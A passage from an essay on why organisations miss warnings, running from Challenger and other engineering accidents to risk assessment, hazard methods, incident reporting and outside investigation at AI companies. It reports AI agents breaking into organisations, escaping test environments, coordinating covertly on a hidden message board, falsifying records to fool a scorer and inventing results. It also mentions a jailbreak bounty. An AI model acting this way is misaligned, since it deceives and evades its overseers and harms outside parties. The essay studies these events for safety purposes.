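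Hot gas had eroded some of the O-rings on those flights, which the design did not allow for. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way through the ring's radius. A ring in a test had failed only when cut to the full radius, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety margin, because it was not supposed to crack at all.

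The rules for approving engine parts loosened in a similar way. NASA originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as it would let an engine fly. It then applied the rule to single components. When turbine blades cracked after 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, the limit became 1,375 seconds rather than half that. Finally, some argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke. Each change had a reason, and someone who saw only the final certificate would not have known that the standard behind it had changed.

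A doubt can also disappear as people summarise it for their superiors. Suppose an engineer's warning has to pass through four reviews, and the person who summarises each review keeps it three times out of four. The warning then has about a 32 per cent chance of reaching the top (0.75⁴), even though nobody intends to hide it.

Feynman gave two possible explanations for the managers' figure. NASA may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, in which case managers knew of the danger and did not tell the government. Or the managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers.

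### Were there warnings that anyone could have recognised?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected her study of Challenger to reveal misconduct by what she called "amoral, calculating managers". After reading the records in the National Archives, she concluded that managers and engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had believed it was safe to fly. In *NASA Cultures* (2006), she attributes this to the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept as normal something their own standards forbid. After the first O-ring damage, engineers calculated that the joint could tolerate more, and that decision became the starting point for the next one. An undamaged ring often followed a damaged one, so a repair seemed to have worked. Later the damage became so common that it looked like ordinary wear.

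Feynman compared flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little evidence that you will survive the next. Vaughan replied that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'" (reprinted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). The two accounts are compatible, because Feynman was describing the danger the astronauts faced and Vaughan what people at NASA believed about it.

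Vaughan names two other causes. The first is that NASA's engineering culture had become a "culture of production" in which schedules and efficiency mattered a great deal, partly because the White House and Congress gave the agency less money than its goals required. The second, which she calls structural secrecy, is that the way NASA was organised kept people who could have intervened from seeing how serious the problem was. Senior reviewers depended on the project groups' analysis, so once those groups had decided that the damage was acceptable, four levels of review approved the same conclusion. Safety staff also relied on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

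On the night before Challenger's launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but this time managers asked them to prove that it was not. The engineers had a well-founded doubt, but too little data from cold flights to prove the shuttle unsafe or measure the risk. A rule that requires measurements will exclude most doubts of this kind. Some engineers, who knew of a reason not to launch but did not know that the shuttle would be lost, fell silent when managers pushed back.

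Vaughan's theory predicts that an organisation that keeps the same habits will have another accident, perhaps with a different part. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven more people. Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981, but people at NASA had failed to recognise the danger and had treated the damage as a maintenance problem. Vaughan found no trail of memos from worried engineers in those years, as there had been with the O-rings. In the two weeks or so between the strike on Columbia and its return, some engineers suspected the danger and asked for satellite pictures of the damage, but managers blocked the requests because they had not gone through the proper channels.

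The sociologist Charles Perrow explained some accidents differently. In a "normal accident", several small faults combine in a way that nobody could have predicted. His main example is the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes. A blocked filter leaked moisture, which tripped valves in the cooling system. Backup valves were closed, but a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck, and its indicator light was wrong. Valves stick and lights fail all the time, so no single fault would have looked like a warning.

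Perrow expects normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in unfamiliar ways, and tight coupling means that one fault leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a failure in its sociology department is unlikely to disrupt its physics department. Perrow did not consider the Challenger disaster a normal accident.

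John Downer adds the "epistemic accident", which happens because engineers had good reasons for a belief that turned out to be wrong. His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243. On 28 April 1988 the Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot strip of its cabin tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft.

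Boeing had designed the cabin wall not to tear open like that. Metal straps divided the skin into panels 10 inches square, and a crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, letting a small flap open and release the pressure. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing tested it by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. Boeing also pressurised and depressurised half a cabin 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles planned for the aircraft in service, without major cracks.

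Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around rivets, but they believed that no such crack could grow to 40 inches between inspections. On flight 243, a row of tiny cracks suddenly joined into one long crack. The aircraft was 19 years old, it flew in warm, salty air, and faulty bonding had let salt water in between its metal sheets. Boeing's test cabin was new, dry and properly bonded. Boeing could have tested a cabin in the aircraft's condition only if it had known that this combination of age, salt and faulty bonding mattered.

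The explanations lead to different predictions, most of which Downer sets out.

| | Normalization of deviance | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where it is most likely | Organisations with production pressure and many layers of approval | Complex, tightly coupled systems | New designs and materials |
| What records from before the accident contain | A fault that people noticed and accepted repeatedly | Minor faults of a kind that happen every day | Tests and theories that support the wrong belief |
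| What kind of accident may follow | Another accepted fault, perhaps in a different part | A different combination of faults | The same failure in other copies of the design |
| What engineers learn about the technology | How dangerous a familiar fault was | Very little | That a theory was wrong |

Vaughan and Downer disagree most about warnings. Vaughan explains why people misread signs of danger or failed to pass them on. Downer replies that before some accidents nothing distinguishes a sign of danger from the ordinary problems of a working technology, so nobody has failed to pass anything on. He also objects to blaming accidents on unresolved doubts, because engineers always have some, and airlines would never fly if they waited for everyone to agree about everything.

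Vaughan accepts part of this, since the shuttle had unexpected faults on every mission and NASA could not have stopped for all of them. But the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had objected to it for a specific reason. The useful test is therefore whether somebody recorded a specific doubt beforehand and who heard it, and by that test Challenger was not an epistemic accident.

Aloha is harder to classify. Engineers already knew that some early 737s had faulty bonding that made the skin crack, but they didn't know the cracks could join up so quickly. American accident investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, while the airline said it had met every official requirement. Downer concedes that some readers will prefer a more conventional explanation, but argues that epistemic accidents must exist because even the best-supported beliefs are sometimes false. That is convincing,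 but it doesn't show how common epistemic accidents are. He accepts that organisational errors may cause most failures, and that people may use his theory to avoid blame.

### Where doubt can get lost in AI companies

Frontier models meet the conditions for all three kinds of accident. The models are new, groups of agents can affect each other quickly and in unfamiliar ways, and developers compete to release their models. But much less is publicly known about how staff pass on doubts at these companies than at NASA, where investigators could read the memos and question the people who wrote them.

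Doubt can fail to reach decision-makers when a risk assessment is reduced to a rating. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low" in September 2026, citing greater uncertainty as a reason in the full document. An executive or minister who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether Anthropic found a new danger or lost confidence in its tests. A summary could mislead someone in this way, but this example doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic was misled.

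A statement by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was distorted in public that month. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as writing that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* reported his estimate as under 10 per cent. A journalist made this mistake, not a developer, but a single retelling was enough to reverse what he wrote.

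Lists of dangers can also filter out doubts. OpenAI, for example, no longer gives its models a risk rating for persuasion, so an employee who worries about persuasion can still tell her manager but has no official rating to challenge. A longer list doesn't necessarily help. The Challenger commission found that NASA's list of critical items contained so many problems that each one seemed less serious.

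The evidence that release schedules silence doubts at AI companies is weaker. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of racing each other. But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, though he feared that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. Both companies paused some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations. Those pauses show that companies can put an obvious danger ahead of their schedules, as NASA did when it grounded the shuttle to fix a cracked fuel duct. But NASA did not ground the shuttle to investigate damage that earlier flights had survived. A better test of an AI company is whether it stops for an ambiguous sign. In June, OpenAI's staff did not stop the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face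 attack after they found the agents' message board.

Outsiders can't question a model that they don't know exists. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (October 2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the policy researcher Charlotte Stix describe companies' internal and often private AI development as a serious threat to society. A developer may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Developers publish system cards when they release models, but most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model.

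At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026 with his colleague Sam Manning, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models inside the companies have not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name one. He also suspected that the tests published before a release did not reflect how the models were used. The day before, Chan and Manning had published a paper on the automation of AI research with co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so the companies' own leaders share at least some of their concerns.

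The companies have confirmed part of the complaint. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three organisations. The people who set up those tests knew that the safeguards were off, unlike the public and the organisations that the agents attacked. But neither company seems to have known that its agents would get out.

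Developers and investigators now also use AI systems to read records too long for people to read themselves. METR's investigators did this after the Hugging Face attack, and Chan called the AI tools they used "super, super unreliable". Spot checks may not reveal how unreliable such tools are. If an AI system seriously misreads 5 per cent of the transcripts, someone who rereads 20 at random has a 36 per cent chance of finding none of these mistakes (0.95²⁰).

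At NASA, an engineer who had noticed the O-ring damage could write a memo, object by telephone or testify afterwards. But if an AI system overlooks a sign of danger in a transcript and no person reads that transcript, nobody at the company has a doubt to pass on. The danger remains an unknown unknown to the staff, even though the evidence is in the company's own files.

### What employees said publicly in 2026

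*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several researchers responsible for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within about a week in February. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to regulate the technology and slow it down.

Coxon resigned on 8 September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had spent only four months at Anthropic and worked on training models, not on safety. But he gave up money by leaving before he owned any of the company's shares.

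Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*). Outsiders can't check private conversations, and some senior people have been quite open. For example, two days before Scripps News published its article on Coxon, OpenAI's chief scientist warned that AI's abilities were growing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them.

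In a public reply to Coxon, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system behave as intended. Both men said that current models could not cause human extinction. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to a later post in which Hubinger said that Anthropic acknowledges the concern in its Risk Report but gives present AI little chance of gaining that kind of power. Anthropic had recently said that it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

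The most direct allegation that a company punished people for sharing doubts came from Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety employees whom OpenAI fired around the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they said that OpenAI had used a pretext to fire them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

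OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It also said it agreed with their recommendations and would keep bringing in outside evaluators. It had let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack, which a company trying to hide its problems would have been less likely to do. Outsiders can't judge the dispute without knowing what information was involved. But even if OpenAI is right, employees who don't know the details may decide it is safer not to talk to outside researchers.

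On 5 October, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified before the New York City Council. One former insider said safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later", according to Gioino (2026) in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. Coxon said he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path. Anthropic's Logan Graham told the council that the company welcomed "smart regulation", according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*.

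Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk, much as Feynman had at NASA. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered, "I don't know", and said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none was acceptable. Dwyer added that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" (Boston 25 News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Dwyer's answer was more candid than NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000. But a strong case that a model will stay under control implies that the chance of losing control is low, and the council could reasonably ask how low.

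## Which practices find what the developers missed?

Safety engineers have several ways to look for dangers that a system's builders missed. They can have a team imagine failures in a fixed order, pay strangers to cause failures, collect reports of near misses, or let outsiders examine the records after an accident. Most of these methods come from older industries such as chemicals and aviation, and there is little evidence of how well they work on AI.

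### Hazard studies with guide words

Chemical engineers use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to look for dangers in a plant. A team divides the plant into parts, such as pipes and tanks, and writes down what each is meant to do. It then combines each intention with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less". If a pipe should carry ten litres of coolant a minute, the team applies "no" by asking what could stop the flow and what would happen next. Mocellin (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, calls HAZOP one of the most structured techniques for studying hazards.

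The team can also try the method on the fictitious coding model. Suppose they study the step where the model finishes a task and deletes the temporary files it created on the customer's machine.

| Guide word | What the model does instead | A cause the team might suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Deletes nothing, so the disk fills up | The run ends before the clean-up |
| More | Deletes files that it didn't create | The customer has a folder with a similar name |
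| Part of | Deletes half the files, which leaves a program broken | The connection drops |
| As well as | Also switches off the program that logs its actions | Logging slows the clean-up |
| Reverse | Puts back files that somebody else deleted | It takes the deletion for an error |
| Other than | Deletes files on another machine | The two machines share a cloud account |

"As well as" leads the team to the behaviour that the contractor reported and the executives never read about. "Other than" leads them to the shared account through which the model wiped 3,000 customers' backups. "Reverse" brings them close to the danger of two copies undoing each other's work, but they will find it only if somebody asks who deleted the files. If everyone assumes the customer did, they will move on to the next row. The example also makes the method look better than it is, because anyone who already knows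 the dangers can easily fit them to the guide words.

The evidence from industry is mixed. Mocellin points out that the number of chemical accidents has stayed roughly constant since 1980 while GDP has doubled, and takes this as a sign of greater commitment to safety. But equipment, training and regulation changed over the same period, so the figures are weak evidence about hazard studies in particular. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), a conference paper on process hazard analysis, reports that examinations of industrial disasters have found hazards that review meetings failed to recognise, and that a "check the box" mentality persists.

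Hospitals use a quicker, related method called the Structured What-If Technique, or SWIFT, in which a team asks "what if" questions prompted by broader words such as "timing" and "amount". *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) notes that earlier research had found low reliability in some of the methods used in health care, meaning that two competent teams could study the same clinic and produce different lists of hazards.

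Such disagreement can be useful, because it gives a rough idea of how much both teams have missed. Suppose one team finds 60 hazards, a second team working separately finds 70, and 30 hazards appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 70 are about half of the total. With a and b for the lengths of the two lists and m for the number of shared items, the estimated total is

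N ≈ ab/m = 60 × 70 / 30 = 140

The teams have found 100 different hazards between them, so about 40 remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For hazards it usually gives too low a figure, because the obvious ones end up on both lists and make m larger. If shared training left both teams with the same blind spot, the hazards in it do not affect the estimate.

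### Why lists fall short for general-purpose models

A HAZOP team needs to know what each part of the system is for. At a plant with 200 parts, five quantities to check at each and seven guide words, the team has 7,000 questions to answer, which is tedious but possible. Nobody can write an equivalent list of parts for a coding model, because customers keep asking it to do new things. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that the complexity and general-purpose nature of frontier models can strain methods that engineers developed for bounded, deterministic systems.

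*ARGOS* (2026) makes a similar criticism of hazard analysis for robots that take spoken or written instructions. Existing tools, including some that use language models in place of human experts, typically start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and look up the risks of each. If somebody tells a household robot to empty the medicine cabinet onto the floor while a toddler is in the room, lifting and navigating may both be safe, but the instruction and the setting together create a danger. *ARGOS* proposes a rival method, so it may overstate the faults of the old ones, but this objection applies to any tool that needs a complete list of functions.

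A study that was sound when the team finished it can also become incomplete as the system changes. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts a method called STPA, in which analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system, then ask when each control action would be unsafe. The adapted version adds a class of dangers that arise when retraining, an update or wider use outpaces the existing safeguards. For example, if the developer lets the coding model send email, the table of guide words for deleting files is still correct but no longer covers everything the product does.

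Developers narrow the search further by concentrating on certain kinds of danger. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do, such as hacking, and on its tendencies, such as deliberately doing badly in a test. The frameworks cover less systematically what the model is connected to and where people use it. That gap mattered in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI let its agents install software through a shared service that was not designed to keep users' activity separate, and the agents used the service's storage to leave each other messages.

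Many organisations start from a taxonomy, a list of risks that somebody else has sorted into categories. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) strongly recommend taxonomies to AI companies because they organise the known risks and feed into other techniques. Examples include the AI Risk Repository and the AI Risk Atlas. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett also warn that a taxonomy without empirical data behind it may give a misleading sense of completeness. A developer that has checked 700 entries may feel that it has considered nearly every danger, but the length of the list is no evidence of that.

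Working backwards from a harm avoids some of this. In the fishbone method, a team starts with an outcome such as "the customer's work is gone" and repeatedly asks what could have caused it. This may lead the team to the two copies even if nobody listed them. Koessler and Schuett recommend the method for uncertain situations, though they think it works poorly for risks that build up through feedback, such as competition between companies. The method also requires somebody to name the harm at the start.

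An incomplete list of risks is more useful if readers can see how the team made it. Ziosi and colleagues say that an organisation's record of risks should include the scope of the search, its assumptions and the methods used. For example, an executive who reads "we assumed one copy of the model per machine" can ask what happens if a machine runs two.

### The premortem

In a premortem, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed badly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason, and the manager uses the results to improve the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in 2007.

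The best-known evidence for the premortem is weaker than Klein suggested. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington and says that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. *The premortem*, Collins's review of the evidence, reports that people who treated an event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons than people who treated it as possible, but that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

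A later experiment did measure quality. According to Collins, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, and the people who ran it had missed some of its most serious risks. A panel of senior academics scored the teams' answers for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more good-quality risks and were more likely to find the ones missed on the real project.

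This is the most relevant experiment on the premortem, because it tested whether the technique could find dangers that qualified people had overlooked. But it included only about 20 teams, all working on one scenario. A torpedo fuse also has a single purpose, which makes its failures easier to imagine than those of a general-purpose model.

Other studies mostly measured confidence. In an experiment with 178 students, Veinott and colleagues (2010) found that a premortem on a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who considered a plan for a university security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups did no better than people working alone. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and neither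 drop in confidence shows that anyone found a hidden fault.

People may also name problems without doing anything about them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that each had about a year to make a game. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons why its project might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, yet few teams simplified their designs. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports four studies with 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence but didn't make people more likely to take action. It also made them more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so teams may behave differently.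 Still, an AI developer that blamed an imagined disaster on hackers would learn little about its own model.

The premortem is probably best at bringing out unknown knowns, because it gives people permission to say what they already know. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners, and a member who had been silent until the premortem said the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Somebody who had seen OpenAI's agents using a message board in late May could have raised it in the same way, if the company had held a premortem and invited that person.

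### Paying people to find failures

Developers can also invite people to try to break a system. Panos Ipeirotis, Foster Provost and Josh Attenberg tested this in *Beat the Machine*, first published in 2011. They had trained programs to classify web pages, for example by whether a page contained hate speech. Developers usually check such a program by having people label a random sample of pages, but if serious errors are rare, the sample will contain few of them. Reviewing the pages with low confidence scores doesn't catch errors the program makes with high confidence either.

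The researchers therefore paid people online to find pages that the program would get wrong, and paid more for errors in which the program was more confident. The participants found more errors than the usual checks did, and many more of the confident ones. Many of the errors were related and exposed whole subjects missing from the training data, so finding one can reveal many failures of the same kind.

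In a 2017 study, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Ece Kamar, Rich Caruana and Eric Horvitz used a computer to direct the search. Suppose a program is trained to tell cats from dogs using only black dogs and white or brown cats. It may then confidently call a white dog a cat. The researchers' method sorts the program's confident answers into groups of similar items, and a person checks a few from each. The method then directs more checks to groups where the person has found errors, while still sampling the rest. If one in five checks of white animals finds an error and no check of black animals does, most checks soon go to white animals. For the same number of checks, the method found more of these confident errors than the simpler methods they compared it with.

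Both methods depend on someone recognising the error. A person can see at once that a dog is not a cat, but may not notice that a plausible medical answer is wrong or that a program contains a subtle security hole. The 2017 method also searches only the data it has, so it can't find the mistake if the collection contains no white dogs.

Developers of language models hire red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published almost 39,000 such attempts by crowd workers. The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to subtler help with unethical acts. The workers could choose their own subjects, so the results were not limited to a list Anthropic wrote.

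Bounties usually reward a narrower kind of find. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, one method that would get a guarded version of Claude to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 people found none. But the guarded version, a prototype, refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 the company put a revised version online for about a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four of them got through all eight levels of the test, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

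The two systems differed, so the second result doesn't prove that the first search missed something. But the searches took similar amounts of effort and had opposite results, so an unclaimed bounty offers little reassurance. The rule of three is for random trials, so it doesn't apply to attackers, who choose what to try, learn from their failures and differ greatly in skill.

The terms of the prize also affect what people look for. A hunter who notices that the guarded model gives dangerous advice about a medicine has no financial reason to report it if the company pays only for jailbreaks. A developer could offer a reward for any surprising and harmful behaviour, but judges would then have to decide case by case what counts. Even an open-ended bounty is unlikely to expose failures that occur only in conditions hunters don't have access to, such as a thousand agents running at once on a company's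 private network.

### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA soon asked NASA to run it instead. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before they add the account to a public database, and they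 send alerts about urgent hazards.

People who report also get some protection from punishment. If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, provided it hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years. It may still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports.

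AI has public incident databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, but the organisations that run them cannot waive penalties as the FAA does. Ziosi and colleagues write that many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious. The databases also cannot contain kinds of incident that have not happened yet.

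Developers have records of many incidents that the public has not seen. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, such as by escaping from test environments or inventing results. Near misses are particularly unlikely to become public because there is no victim to complain and no harm for journalists to report, as when one of OpenAI's agents tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May.

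With a confidential reporting system like aviation's, an OpenAI engineer could have described the agents' message board in late May, and testers at other companies could have checked their own systems for one. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation because there are only a few frontier developers. A report that mentioned a thousand agents and a particular software service might identify both the company and the engineer. To prevent this, the staff who received the reports would have to leave out details that other testers might need.

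Even in aviation, reports cover only what somebody noticed and chose to report. Two million reports can't show how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many pilots didn't report it. The problem is worse for AI agents that work without supervision, since there may be no human witness.

### What access do outside investigators get?

Outside investigators can ask questions that employees have not thought of or do not want to ask, but their terms of access determine how far they can pursue those questions. In late July 2026, METR described what a thorough investigation of an AI incident would require. It then reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July to study the Hugging Face attack, on narrower terms than those it had described.

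| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
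| Weeks or months | Six days |

The agreement listed seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they worked together or concealed their actions. METR did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. A developer would also need answers to these last three questions to prevent another incident.

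METR's understanding of the events changed as OpenAI gave it more access during the investigation. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, METR would have published with a much narrower view of the events.

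OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR had given the company a private version with more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Readers can't see the missing material, but METR, an outside organization, did. It states at the top of the report that, apart from the omissions it noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

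METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. In an unusually frank footnote, METR says that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that its researchers were "consciously aware that we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions. The admission makes METR more credible in one way but less in another, because the wording may be softer than it would otherwise have been and readers can't tell where.

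Compulsory access would remove much of this pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, can demand records by subpoena and does not need an airline's permission to publish its findings. It still relies on manufacturers for technical help. To make cooperation less risky for them, the law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An equivalent body for AI could choose its own questions without worrying about losing access. But it would need staff who understood the models, and companies might share less with it than with an investigator they trust.

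In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a voluntary alternative, in which outside evaluators work inside AI companies instead of arriving after an accident. The news agency ANI reported that he committed Anthropic to the plan and that Sam Altman pledged to match it at OpenAI. An evaluator already working there could notice something like the message board while it was still a minor oddity. But the company can still control the findings, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its 11 weeks there. A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment, and may be most tempted to do so when the evaluators have found something embarrassing.

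### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 addresses the same subjects.

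The California law's definition of an incident leaves out most near misses. It covers stolen or altered model weights, or loss of control over a model, if somebody dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack caused no such harm. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' falsified records might qualify, but a lawyer could argue that they were aimed at an automatic scorer and that the risk of catastrophe had not risen. An aviation regulator that collected reports only of incidents this severe would not have collected one about the United crew's narrow escape in 1974.

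SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors, and to say in their reports on new models to what extent such assessors were involved. It does not require an independent audit, so a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that outside assessors did very little.

The law also forbids developers from punishing certain employees for warning of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these warnings and send monthly updates on the company's response to anyone who uses it. But the protection is for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who trains models and notices something odd. It also covers only what employees tell the state attorney general, federal authorities,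 or people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover talking to outside safety organisations, which Mikita Balesni says OpenAI faulted him for doing.

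## How can decision-makers be shown what remains unknown?

An employee who has a doubt about a model, and a safe way to report it, still has to explain it so that an executive or minister understands it correctly. Climate scientists and American intelligence analysts have the same problem, and both follow written rules that separate how likely something is from how good the evidence for that judgement is.

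Suppose two engineers each tell the head of their company that the fictitious coding model has a 2 per cent chance of corrupting a customer's database. One has run 5,000 tests, and the other is guessing from a single bug report. If the head of the company knew this, she might release the model in the first case and ask for a month of testing in the second, but she can't tell the two cases apart from the number alone.

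### Scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask IPCC authors to judge how strong the evidence for a finding is and how far experts agree on it, then combine the two judgements into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Authors who can also put a probability on the finding add a phrase from a fixed list to express it. They must explain in the text how they got from the evidence to the rating.

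American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015. The directive has a similar list of phrases with different numbers.

| Phrase | IPCC | Directive 203 |
| --- | --- | --- |
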